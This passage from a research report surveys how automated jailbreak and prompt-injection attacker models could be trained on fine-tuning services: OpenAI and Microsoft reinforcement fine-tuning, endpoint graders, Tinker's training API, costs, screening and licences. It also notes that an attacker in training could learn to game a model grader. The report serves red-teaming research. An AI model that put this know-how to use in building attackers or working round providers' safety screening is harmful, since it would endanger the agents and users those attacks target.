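Later researchers have used supervised training in similar ways. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) trains its attacker on 529 pairs of requests and story-based jailbreaks, which people wrote by hand and then refined against the target. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) first trains its attacker to imitate 397 example conversations, because the model otherwise often refuses to attack, and then improves it through reinforcement learning.

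### A second attacker on the same service

Published attackers trained through a closed service seem to be rare. In a later example, *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025), Ke, Lai and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's platform. They had tried Gemini, Mistral and Llama 2 as attackers and found GPT-3.5 the least restrictive. They trained it on 520 harmful requests rewritten with the five best techniques from Zeng and colleagues' list.

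They tried to add what the first paraphraser lacked, which was feedback from the targets. In each round, the attacker rewrote 50 requests and the researchers sent the results to five models. They then combined the five success rates into one score, with more weight on the models that were harder to break, and gave the attacker that score before the next round. Between the first round and the fourth, the success rate rose from 64% to 90% on GPT-4 and from 36% to 68% on Llama 2. (One of the paper's tables swaps the columns for Llama 2 and Vicuna, as the weighted scores reveal.)

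This feedback is much weaker than reinforcement learning. As the paper describes it, the score goes into the attacker's instructions and doesn't change its weights. The attacker also gets only one number for 50 requests and five targets, so it can't work out from the score which prompts failed or why. Some of the improvement may come just from rewriting the prompts again.

Some of the improvement may not be real. Ke and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and they report that the prompts drifted further from the original request with each round. The same combination inflated AdvPrompter's scores. They screened out drifted prompts manually and stopped after four rounds because the drift had become too severe. The 50 test requests also appear to be among the 520 in the training data, since both sets come from AdvBench. Ke and colleagues conclude that their method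 generally outperforms the original paraphraser, but they compare their own rates with published ones from the much stricter judge.

### After the base model's retirement

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the original experiment exactly. In September 2024, OpenAI shut down the version of GPT-3.5 that the scan had targeted. An August 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models and for the version of GPT-4 that the paraphraser had attacked. By November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included either, which suggests that the shutdowns went ahead. Both paraphrasers have therefore almost certainly stopped working, unless OpenAI made a special arrangement to keep them running.

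Zeng and colleagues withheld their paraphraser to prevent misuse, but even they can use it only for as long as OpenAI runs the base model, as with any attacker trained through a closed service. Researchers who train on open weights can also withhold an attacker, and they keep a private copy that doesn't depend on a provider.

The method is easier to reproduce than the model. Zeng and colleagues released the list of techniques and their code for prompting a model to write the examples. In October 2024, they made their jailbreak prompts easier to obtain because the attack had become "less effective" since they disclosed it. Another group could use these materials to train an open model and test it on Llama-2-7b-chat, whose weights remain available. If that attacker scored below 92%, the group couldn't tell whether the original result was too high or whether the new base model, examples or judge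 had lowered the score. Fine-tuning a newer OpenAI model as the attacker is becoming impractical because the company is winding down self-serve fine-tuning.

The paraphraser's prompts have stayed in use longer than the paraphraser itself. The tests in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) include 50 AdvBench requests that the fine-tuned paraphraser rewrote. Researchers can still use these prompts to compare models on the same attacks, but not to learn how those models would fare against a paraphraser trained on prompts that work today.

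## Reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI and Microsoft: could it train an attacker?

Zeng and colleagues' persuasive paraphraser learned only from 230 successful attacks. OpenAI later added reinforcement fine-tuning to its service, and Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, offers its own version. The customer supplies a scoring function, called a grader, and the provider trains a closed model to score well on it. RL-Hammer and most other recent attackers also learn from scores, so the service looks like a natural way to train an attacker.

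Nobody appears to have published an attacker trained this way. The best evidence on whether it could work is the companies' own documentation.

### One training job

According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the customer writes a grader, uploads prompts with some held back for validation, and starts the job. The service samples several answers to each prompt, scores each one with the grader, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training continues until the data runs out or the customer stops the job. The customer then uses the finished model through OpenAI's ordinary interface.

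The process resembles GRPO, but the guide doesn't name the algorithm. In attacker training, each prompt would describe a goal, such as getting an agent to forward an email. Each answer would be an attempted attack, and the score would record whether it worked.

A job can use up to 50,000 training examples, enough for the 36,220 instructions that Padmakumar and colleagues used. Each example can also include extra fields for the grader to use, such as a rubric for that example's goal.

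According to the guide's metrics, one step of a real job took 12 minutes, and the grader scored about 500 answers in that step. At that rate, the 99,200 attacks implied by RL-Hammer's settings would take about 40 hours, plus any time spent waiting for the target to reply.

The guide lists only one supported base model, o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025. It is old by now but probably still much more capable than the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that PISmith and RL-Hammer started from.

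OpenAI warns that reinforcement fine-tuning can't teach a model a task it never succeeds at. This is the sparse reward problem that RL-Hammer had to solve. OpenAI also recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve.

### What a grader can reach

When a service trains a model to answer questions about company policy, the grader needs only the answer. To grade an attack, somebody has to send it to the target and look at the reply, because the attack's text doesn't show whether it works.

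OpenAI's *Graders* describes several kinds of grader. The simplest compare the model's answer with a reference text. Others run the customer's Python code or use another language model to score the answer. All of them work from the answer and the extra fields in the training example, and none can contact an outside target.

The Python grader has no network access, so it can't send an attack to an external target model. It can't contain a realistic target either, because its code has to be smaller than 256 kilobytes and even the smallest GPT-2 takes up about 250 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. The available packages also don't include the usual software for running language models.

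The other option is a model grader. OpenAI allows nine of its own models as graders: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini. One of these could read an attack and estimate how likely it is to succeed. AutoInject uses GPT-4o mini in a similar way, but it also tests every suffix on the real target. Without those tests, the attacker would learn to write attacks that look convincing to the grader, whether or not they work.

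The attack could also work on the grader. OpenAI warns that models sometimes learn to exploit weaknesses in a model grader. An attacker in training would be especially likely to do so, because it is learning to write text that makes a language model disobey its instructions. If a language model reads that text to assign the reward, manipulating the grader is the most direct way to score well.

In that sense, the grader could serve as a target, but not a very useful one. It replies with a number and a short explanation in a fixed format, so the attacker would learn to change scores instead of diverting an agent from its task. The grader must also be one of nine listed models, so developers couldn't use their own systems as the target, or even their own fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models.

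Each episode on OpenAI's service is a single turn. The customer can define tools for the model and have the grader score its tool calls, but the model can't carry on an exchange with an outside system. This rules out attackers like AdvGRPO's and GPT-Red, which need the target's replies partway through an attack.

### Microsoft's endpoint grader

Microsoft's service has nearly the same design. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide listed o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as available by invitation. Microsoft (2026) had moved GPT-5 tuning out of preview in May, but customers still needed approval. The service's Python grader also has no network access. According to the guide, customers could use only GPT-4o and o3-mini as model graders, although Microsoft (2026) had announced in April that they could also use three GPT-4.1 models.

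The important difference is the endpoint grader, which Microsoft offers in a private preview. According to *Agentic Reinforcement fine-tuning*, Microsoft's guide for preview customers, the training service sends each answer, with its training example, to a web address the customer chooses. The customer's server returns a score, and training continues as usual.

The server can calculate that score in any way. It could send the attack to a target, have a judge decide from the reply whether the attack succeeded, and return the result. That would put an outside target in the training loop, which OpenAI's own graders can't do.

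The technical limits would probably be manageable. The service waits up to ten minutes for a score, which is long enough for many agents to finish a task. Microsoft recommends a server that can handle 50 requests per second. At that rate, all 99,200 attacks in an RL-Hammer run could reach the server in 33 minutes, so the main constraints would be how fast the model writes attacks and how quickly and cheaply the target responds.

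An endpoint grader would also help with other parts of the published methods. The server could add the scores from an easy target and a robust one, as RL-Hammer does. It could store every earlier prompt and reward new ones for differing from them, as curiosity-driven red teaming requires. If the target had open weights, the server could measure the target's probabilities and use them to score some failed attacks higher than others.

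The same preview removes the single-turn limit. Alicia Frame (2025), in *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*, writes that o4-mini and GPT-5 can call a customer's own tools as they reason during training. One of those tools could send a draft attack to the target and return the target's reply, much like the tool GPT-Red used. The preview guide's sample job allows ten steps per episode. Each episode has its own identifier, which stays the same across tool calls, so the tool server could tell one attempt from another. The service also sends this identifier to the grader.

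All of this is an inference from documentation written for business customers, who might use the tools to search a database or process a return. Microsoft requires customers to apply for the preview and follow its code of conduct. It doesn't say whether it would accept red teaming as a use.

The preview also allows only one active training run at a time, with up to ten more queued. This limit would allow training one general attacker but would be impractical for AutoInject, which trains separately on each combination of tasks. If each run took an hour and a half, as AutoInject's did, training on all 949 combinations would take 59 days.

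### A fixed algorithm and a model that may refuse

An endpoint grader lets the customer control the reward but not the loss. Microsoft lists four settings specific to reinforcement fine-tuning: how often to evaluate the model, how many samples to use each time, how much compute to spend on exploration, and how much reasoning effort the model uses. It doesn't list a setting for the KL penalty, a bonus for randomness, or extra weight for rare successes.

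This matters most for PISmith, which did much worse without the reward for randomness or the extra weight. RL-Hammer depends on removing the KL penalty, and neither company says whether its service uses one. AutoInject kept its KL penalty when attacking commercial models and still improved, so a service with a fixed penalty might be able to train a useful attacker.

The exploration setting might make up for some of this if it makes the service sample more answers to each prompt, because each group would then be more likely to contain a rare success. But Microsoft describes the setting only as a multiplier on the compute used for exploration.

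Customers can combine several scores with a formula, which is enough to implement RL-Hammer's format rule. The formula can multiply the attack's score by a second score that is 1 for the correct format and 0 otherwise, so a badly formatted attack scores 0. But the training algorithm receives only the combined score, so unlike AdvGRPO, it can't compare attacks on each reward separately. The customer would have to choose the formula's weights carefully to keep well-written but useless attacks from scoring too high.

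The base model is another obstacle. OpenAI and Microsoft offer models with safety training, which often refuse to write attacks. If o4-mini refused every time, every answer would score zero and training couldn't begin. AdvGRPO came close to this with Qwen3.5-9B before adding a reward for reasoning that stayed committed to the attack.

That solution isn't available on OpenAI's service, because the grader receives the model's answer and tool calls but not its private reasoning. A customer also can't start by training o4-mini on example attacks, since OpenAI supports only reinforcement fine-tuning for that model.

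Refusals may not prevent a model from learning to attack, however. Padmakumar and colleagues turned a safety-trained model into an effective attacker, and Zeng and colleagues did the same with GPT-3.5. Reinforcement learning needs only a few successful attempts to build on, so a model that refuses most of the time could still learn.

OpenAI saves a checkpoint each time it validates the model and keeps the three with the highest validation scores. This could discard the most useful version of an attacker. In Padmakumar and colleagues' experiment, success on some held-out goals peaked before success on the training goals did. A trainer with open weights can keep every checkpoint and compare them later.

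### Screening the data and testing the finished model

OpenAI checks an attacker model's training at two points. When a job starts, an automated system screens the training and validation data, and the job can't go ahead unless the data passes. After training, OpenAI tests how the finished model behaves in 13 categories, including hate, threats, violence, sexual content, self-harm and advice on committing illegal acts.

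Each category has its own threshold. If the model fails too many tests in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. A customer who pauses a job to try the partly trained model has to wait for a safety screening of that version too.

Data for training a jailbreak attacker is very likely to fail the first check. AdvBench, which AdvPrompter and AdvGRPO train on, consists of harmful requests, and Padmakumar and colleagues' goals include insults, slurs and threats. The result for prompt injections is harder to predict, because many of them ask an agent to do something ordinary, such as sending an email or changing a price, and the harm comes from the user not having asked for it.

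The second check could be a problem even if the first isn't, because it tests whether a model engages too readily with harmful goals, and an attacker has to engage with them instead of refusing. The guide describes no separate standard for a model that only a red team will use.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar pair of checks. Before training, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and fails the job if any of this content exceeds a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and withholds the model if it gives harmful responses too often. Customers don't pay for jobs that fail either check. The page covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so Microsoft may check reinforcement fine-tuning jobs differently.

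Customers report that OpenAI's screening also rejects harmless data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer describes a dataset that the service accepted for GPT-3.5 but rejected for GPT-4.1-mini and several other newer models. The customer says OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged none of the entries, even at a very strict threshold of 0.001. Another customer in the thread complains that OpenAI can accept a dataset and then block it a month later.

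In a second thread, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports the same problem and asks whether the training filter is stricter than the public tool or adds up small risks across the file. Another participant reports it too.

Only these customers have seen their data, so nobody else can confirm that it was harmless. But their accounts suggest that data can pass the public tool and still fail the training filter. A red team would therefore have no reliable way to check in advance whether OpenAI would accept its data.

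The difference between models also limits what we can conclude from the persuasive paraphraser. OpenAI's service accepted the paraphraser's training examples for GPT-3.5, but its screening might reject them for a newer model.

Harmful training jobs have also passed providers' filters in published tests, so the filters make it harder to train an attacker on a closed service but don't rule it out.

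### Can researchers get an exemption?

Microsoft lets approved customers change the content filters on the models they deploy, but this approval doesn't seem to cover the checks it runs during training. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes an organisation with such approval that was training a classifier. The job failed because Microsoft's check flagged 70 items in the validation file as violent. The classifier needed those examples, so Ayala asked whether the organisation could change the training check as well.

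Microsoft's documentation suggests that reinforcement fine-tuning couldn't train an attacker. Customers can't change the thresholds for checking data and finished models, and their own filter settings don't affect those thresholds.

The rules are stricter still for the endpoint-grader preview, the service best suited to training an attacker. Microsoft says it will not approve modified content filtering or modified abuse monitoring for any subscription that takes part.

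OpenAI's guide doesn't mention exemptions for researchers. It advises customers whose models fail to check which categories caused the failure and retrain. OpenAI could still make private arrangements. It already seems to give some customers special access to models for security work, though permission to use these models doesn't include permission to train them. Its list of retiring models includes a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI tells users to replace it with the most capable cyber model available to them, which implies that customers have different levels of access.

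### Which attackers the services could train

The table shows what each published method requires. "Custom loss" means a change to the training algorithm that users can't make through a grader. The last column gives the closed service that comes closest to supporting the method, ignoring content filters.

| Attacker | Custom loss | Target in the loop | Target probabilities | Multi-turn episodes | Data likely to be screened out | Closest service |
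|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably not | Endpoint grader |
| AdvPrompter | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| ProAdvPrompter, second stage | No | Between rounds | No | No | Yes | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Persuasive paraphraser | No | No | No | No | Yes | Supervised fine-tuning |
| RL-Hammer | Yes, no KL penalty | Yes | No | No | Yes for jailbreaks, unclear for injections | Endpoint grader |
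| AutoInject | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Endpoint grader |
| PISmith | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Endpoint grader |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Endpoint grader |
| AdvGRPO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Endpoint grader with tools |
| GPT-Red | Not published | Yes | Often | Yes | Trained in-house | Endpoint grader with tools |

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service can't run any of these methods as published. Eight need the target's response during training, and the service has no connection to a target. The other two use supervised fine-tuning. For most attackers, the missing connection is a bigger obstacle than the fixed loss.

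AdvPrompter doesn't fit any of the services, because its search needs the attacker's next-token proposals throughout training. An endpoint grader couldn't supply them, because it receives only finished answers.

Curiosity-driven red teaming is the only method whose training inputs, film reviews and ordinary instructions, are clearly harmless. The finished attacker would still have to pass the behaviour tests, and the customer would lose the entropy bonus.

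GPT-Red's self-play would not be possible through reinforcement fine-tuning on these services. A customer could approximate self-play by alternating between jobs that train the attacker and jobs that train the target, but each switch would require another round of screening and testing.

The most promising candidate is a simplified RL-Hammer that writes prompt injections. An endpoint grader could supply its joint reward and format rule, and its data might pass the screening. The main technical uncertainty is whether the service applies a KL penalty.

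### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never used the service. On July 2, it also excluded organisations that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

Reinforcement fine-tuning almost certainly ended before the official closing date. In August, OpenAI gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. By November 18, o4-mini was no longer on the company's list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the retirement went ahead. Since the service supported no other base model, customers would have lost it 75 days early. They would also have lost any attacker they had already trained, unless OpenAI agreed to keep it running for them.

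OpenAI is also retiring the models it permits as graders. Four of the nine, including o4-mini itself, had the same October shutdown date. OpenAI plans to retire o3 on December 11 and the other four on January 14, 2027.

Supervised fine-tuning will end soon too. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their remaining smaller versions also shut down on January 14, along with any models fine-tuned from them. An attacker fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day would work for about eight days. This leaves no practical way to repeat Zeng and colleagues' method on OpenAI's own platform.

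Microsoft has a different schedule. As of June 2026, its retirement dates allowed customers to train GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027 and use the resulting models until October 14, 2027. Its reinforcement fine-tuning guide still listed both o4-mini and GPT-5 in June 2026. An outside team wanting to train an attacker on OpenAI's closed models would therefore have to go through Microsoft, and would need a place in the private preview to include a target in the training loop.

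Google and Amazon have also let customers tune some of their closed models, Gemini and Nova. The same requirements would apply there. Supervised tuning could teach a model to imitate attacks the customer had already collected, but learning from new attempts would require a scoring function that can reach the target.

Microsoft's service also offers supervised fine-tuning of models whose weights are public. Frame lists Qwen3 32B, Ministral 3B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. Customers don't need their own hardware, but they must use the training methods Microsoft provides. A trainer who also wants to choose the loss needs a service that rents out hardware and leaves the training loop to the customer.

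## Tinker: training open weights on a rented service

Tinker is a service of this kind. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched it in October 2025. The customer writes a program that controls the training, and the company supplies the GPUs. According to *Tinker*, the overview in the company's documentation, the program can run on a computer without a GPU.

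### Four operations

The program controls training through four main operations. `sample` has the current model generate text. `forward_backward` takes some text and a loss function and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. `optim_step` uses that gradient to update the weights, and `save_state` stores a checkpoint. Tinker trains only with LoRA, which RL-Hammer and AdvPrompter also used.

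On Tinker, the customer's program runs the training loop. After sampling an attack, it can send the attack to any target it can reach, wait for the reply and score it however the customer likes before the gradient is computed. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, by contrast, runs the loop for the customer and calls the customer's grader at one fixed point.

The customer can also choose the loss. Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* lists built-in options for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and customers can write their own if none of these fits. This may seem to require running the customer's code next to the model, but the chain rule allows the work to be split. If ℓₜ is the log-probability that the model assigns to token t, the gradient of any loss L computed from these log-probabilities is

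$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_t}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_t.$$

The first factor depends only on the log-probabilities, so the customer's computer can compute it, but the second requires the model's weights, so Tinker computes it. As Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains, Tinker sends the log-probabilities to the customer, whose program returns one number for each. Tinker then uses those numbers to compute the exact gradient without receiving the loss function. The extra pass through the model increases the computation by half and can make the step take up to three times as long.

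A custom loss receives log-probabilities only for the tokens the customer lists, not for the model's whole vocabulary, so a reward for randomness like PISmith's would have to use an estimate from the sampled attacks. Tinker's documented operations also don't include computing gradients through a target back to the prompt text, so GCG would still need the trainer's own hardware.

### A GRPO attacker on Tinker

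RL-Hammer and most of the other recent attackers use GRPO, which compares several attacks on the same goal. One training step would divide between the two computers as follows.

| Step | Where it runs | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Write eight attacks for each goal | Tinker | `sample` |
| Send each attack to the target and score the reply | Customer's side | – |
| Turn each group of scores into advantages | Customer's side | – |
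| Compute the gradient, weighting each attack by its advantage | Tinker | `forward_backward` |
| Update the attacker | Tinker | `optim_step` |
| Save a checkpoint from time to time | Tinker | `save_state` |

This mapping is an inference from the documentation, but the training tool retrain already uses Tinker this way. When it runs on the service, it samples answers in groups, scores them on the user's machine and then makes the same two calls to update the model.

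Most of the changes that distinguish the published attackers would go in the customer's own program. It could add the scores from an easy target and a robust one, as RL-Hammer does, and leave out the KL penalty. It could multiply the advantages of rare successes, as PISmith does, or normalise each reward separately, as AdvGRPO does. For an attacker that holds conversations, the program would add the target's reply to the prompt and call `sample` again.

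Even AdvPrompter's search looks feasible on Tinker, because `sample` can propose one token at a time. None of the closed services could run this search. With 390 rounds and 30-token suffixes, it would take 11,700 sequential steps, or about 16 hours at five seconds a step. The trainer would still need access to the target's probabilities.

### Models, prices and checkpoints

In late 2026, Tinker offers several dozen configurations of open models from Qwen, Nvidia, GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and OpenAI, as well as Thinking Machines Lab's own Inkling models. The table lists some of them, with prices in dollars per million tokens, from Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*.

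| Model | Parameters | Reading input | Writing output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 0.33 | 1.005 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.195 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 9 billion | 0.30 | 0.807 | 1.463 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.396 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 6.00 | 25.00 | 32.00 |

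Inkling 2 Small is almost 150 times larger than Qwen3.5-4B but costs about as much to sample from, because it uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token. The list also includes two Qwen base models without chat training, which suit a trainer who wants to avoid refusals. Padmakumar and colleagues turned Qwen3-8B into an attacker.

Customers can only choose models on the list, and the list changes. In June 2026, Thinking Machines Lab retired all its Llama models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Wen and colleagues used for RL-Hammer, so nobody can now repeat their experiment exactly on Tinker.

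But retirement doesn't destroy an already trained attacker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* describes how to download the trained weights and either merge them into the public base model or load them alongside it. The customer can then run the attacker anywhere, whereas the two persuasive paraphrasers worked only as long as OpenAI kept running GPT-3.5.

Customers can also keep as many checkpoints as they are willing to pay for, while OpenAI's service keeps only three. Thinking Machines Lab's *What's new* describes a free plan that covers 100 checkpoints or 100 gigabytes, whichever comes first, and a paid plan at $0.10 per gigabyte per month.

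### What a run would cost

The costs below are for a full RL-Hammer run of 99,200 attacks. They assume that the attacker is Qwen3-8B, that each instruction takes 500 tokens and each attack 300, that training goes over each attack once, and that repeated instructions get no discount.

| Work | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading instructions | 49.6 million | $0.195 | $9.67 |
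| Writing attacks | 29.8 million | $0.60 | $17.86 |
| Training on both | 79.4 million | $0.44 | $34.92 |
| Total | | | $62.45 |

A custom loss would raise the total to about $97, because Thinking Machines Lab charges the full training price for the extra pass. Having the attacker write 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each attack would raise the total more, to about $270 with a built-in loss. The same run on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest model on the service, would cost about $15,000.

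Three passes through Padmakumar and colleagues' training data, or roughly 543,000 attacks, would cost about $340 at 800 tokens per attack, without reasoning.

These figures exclude the costs of the target and the judge. Queries to a commercial target could add $500 to $5,000, so training a small attacker would be the cheaper part of the project.

They also assume that the first run works, but a project normally includes failed runs, tests and comparisons between settings. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reports an example from Thinking Machines Lab in which Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B by itself. It prepared the data, wrote the evaluation, compared training methods and corrected mistakes. The project took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. An attacker project would probably need a similar allowance for trial and error, plus the target's fees.

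### What the terms allow

Sign-up has been open to the public since Thinking Machines Lab ended its waiting list in December 2025, according to its announcement, also titled *Tinker*. The terms exclude people under sanctions and require customers to give accurate information about themselves, but not to explain what a model is for.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) neither permit nor forbid red teaming by name, but several of the general rules could still apply to it. Customers may not use the service to promote hatred, violence or harm, or in any way that the company, at its sole discretion, considers harmful or objectionable to others. They also may not send malicious code or threatening or obscene material through it. A training set of jailbreak goals such as AdvBench could fall under these rules if a reviewer ignored its purpose.

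Single-turn training would keep some of the worst material off Tinker, because the target's replies go to the customer's program instead. A multi-turn attacker has to read those replies, so they would pass through Tinker as input.

Another rule forbids uses that violate a contractual obligation. If the target's provider bans adversarial testing in its terms, a customer who trains an attacker against that target without permission could break both contracts. Developers who attack their own systems, or open models on their own machines, don't have this problem.

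Thinking Machines Lab differs from OpenAI and Microsoft mainly in when it enforces its rules. Its terms let the company monitor use, by automated or manual review, and suspend a customer immediately, but they don't mention screening data before training or testing the finished model. A red team could therefore start without approval, but it might lose access in the middle of a run.

Under the standard terms, a separate enterprise agreement takes precedence where the two conflict, so customers who want more certainty can ask for it in writing. Thinking Machines Lab also funds outside safety research under its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), but that doesn't guarantee it would approve training an attacker model.

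### The licence of the base model

Tinker's customers must also follow the licence of whichever model they train. Qwen3-8B comes with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the model for. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 includes a use policy that bans creating malicious code or interfering with computer systems, so whether it allows an attacker model is more open to dispute.

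Thinking Machines Lab's own models have the strictest conditions of these. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to the Inkling weights even after a customer downloads them. It bans using them to create malicious materials or anything that could impair the intended operation of a computer system, which arguably includes a prompt injection that diverts an agent from its task. It also bans removing the model's safeguards to produce prohibited content, and training an attacker usually weakens its refusals. The policy has no exception for security research, although the company can agree to different conditions in writing. For most red teams, Qwen3-8B would be legally safer than Inkling, though Inkling 2 Small is far more capable.

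### Similar services

Tinker's interface has spread to competitors. Fireworks AI supports custom losses through Tinker's own software, with the loss again running on the customer's computer. Baseten offers nearly the same set of operations and lets customers download checkpoints. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a training server that can also update all of a model's weights instead of only a LoRA adapter. A trainer who writes an attacker's training loop for one of these services could probably move it to another with modest changes, so one company's decision to retire a model or suspend an account would matter less.

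Prime Intellect's Hosted Training also runs reinforcement learning on open models. Its *Models & Pricing* page listed prices per million tokens, much like Tinker's. According to a later version, which lists GPUs by the hour, on-demand runs can download a model from Hugging Face, a public library of models, if the service doesn't already have a copy. This would give a trainer a much wider choice of starting models, possibly including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or a model whose refusals someone has already removed.

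However, hourly pricing is less suitable for training attackers. AutoInject spent most of each run waiting for the target to respond. A customer who rents GPUs by the hour pays for this waiting time unless the GPUs have other work to do, but a customer who pays by the token does not.

### Control without holding the weights

While training runs on Tinker, the weights stay on Thinking Machines Lab's computers. The customer chooses the loss, puts a target model in the training loop and decides when to save by exchanging text and numbers with the service. None of this requires public weights, so OpenAI could offer the same four operations for a GPT model without releasing its weights.

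Thinking Machines Lab's service terms already allow for such an arrangement. Customers may fine-tune the company's own models but may not download the weights unless the company agrees in writing. The company later published Inkling's weights, but the interface would have worked the same way if it hadn't.

Closed providers have reasons to offer less than Tinker does. A customer who controls the loss and the data can train a model to stop refusing, and detailed log-probabilities make it easier to copy a model's abilities into another one. But a provider could expose these operations and still oversee their use. It would generate every attack and receive every token used in training, so it could screen the text. It could also restrict access to approved red teams and keep the finished attacker on its own servers. Closed providers therefore choose to fix the loss and leave out a connection to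 a target, just as they choose what content to permit.
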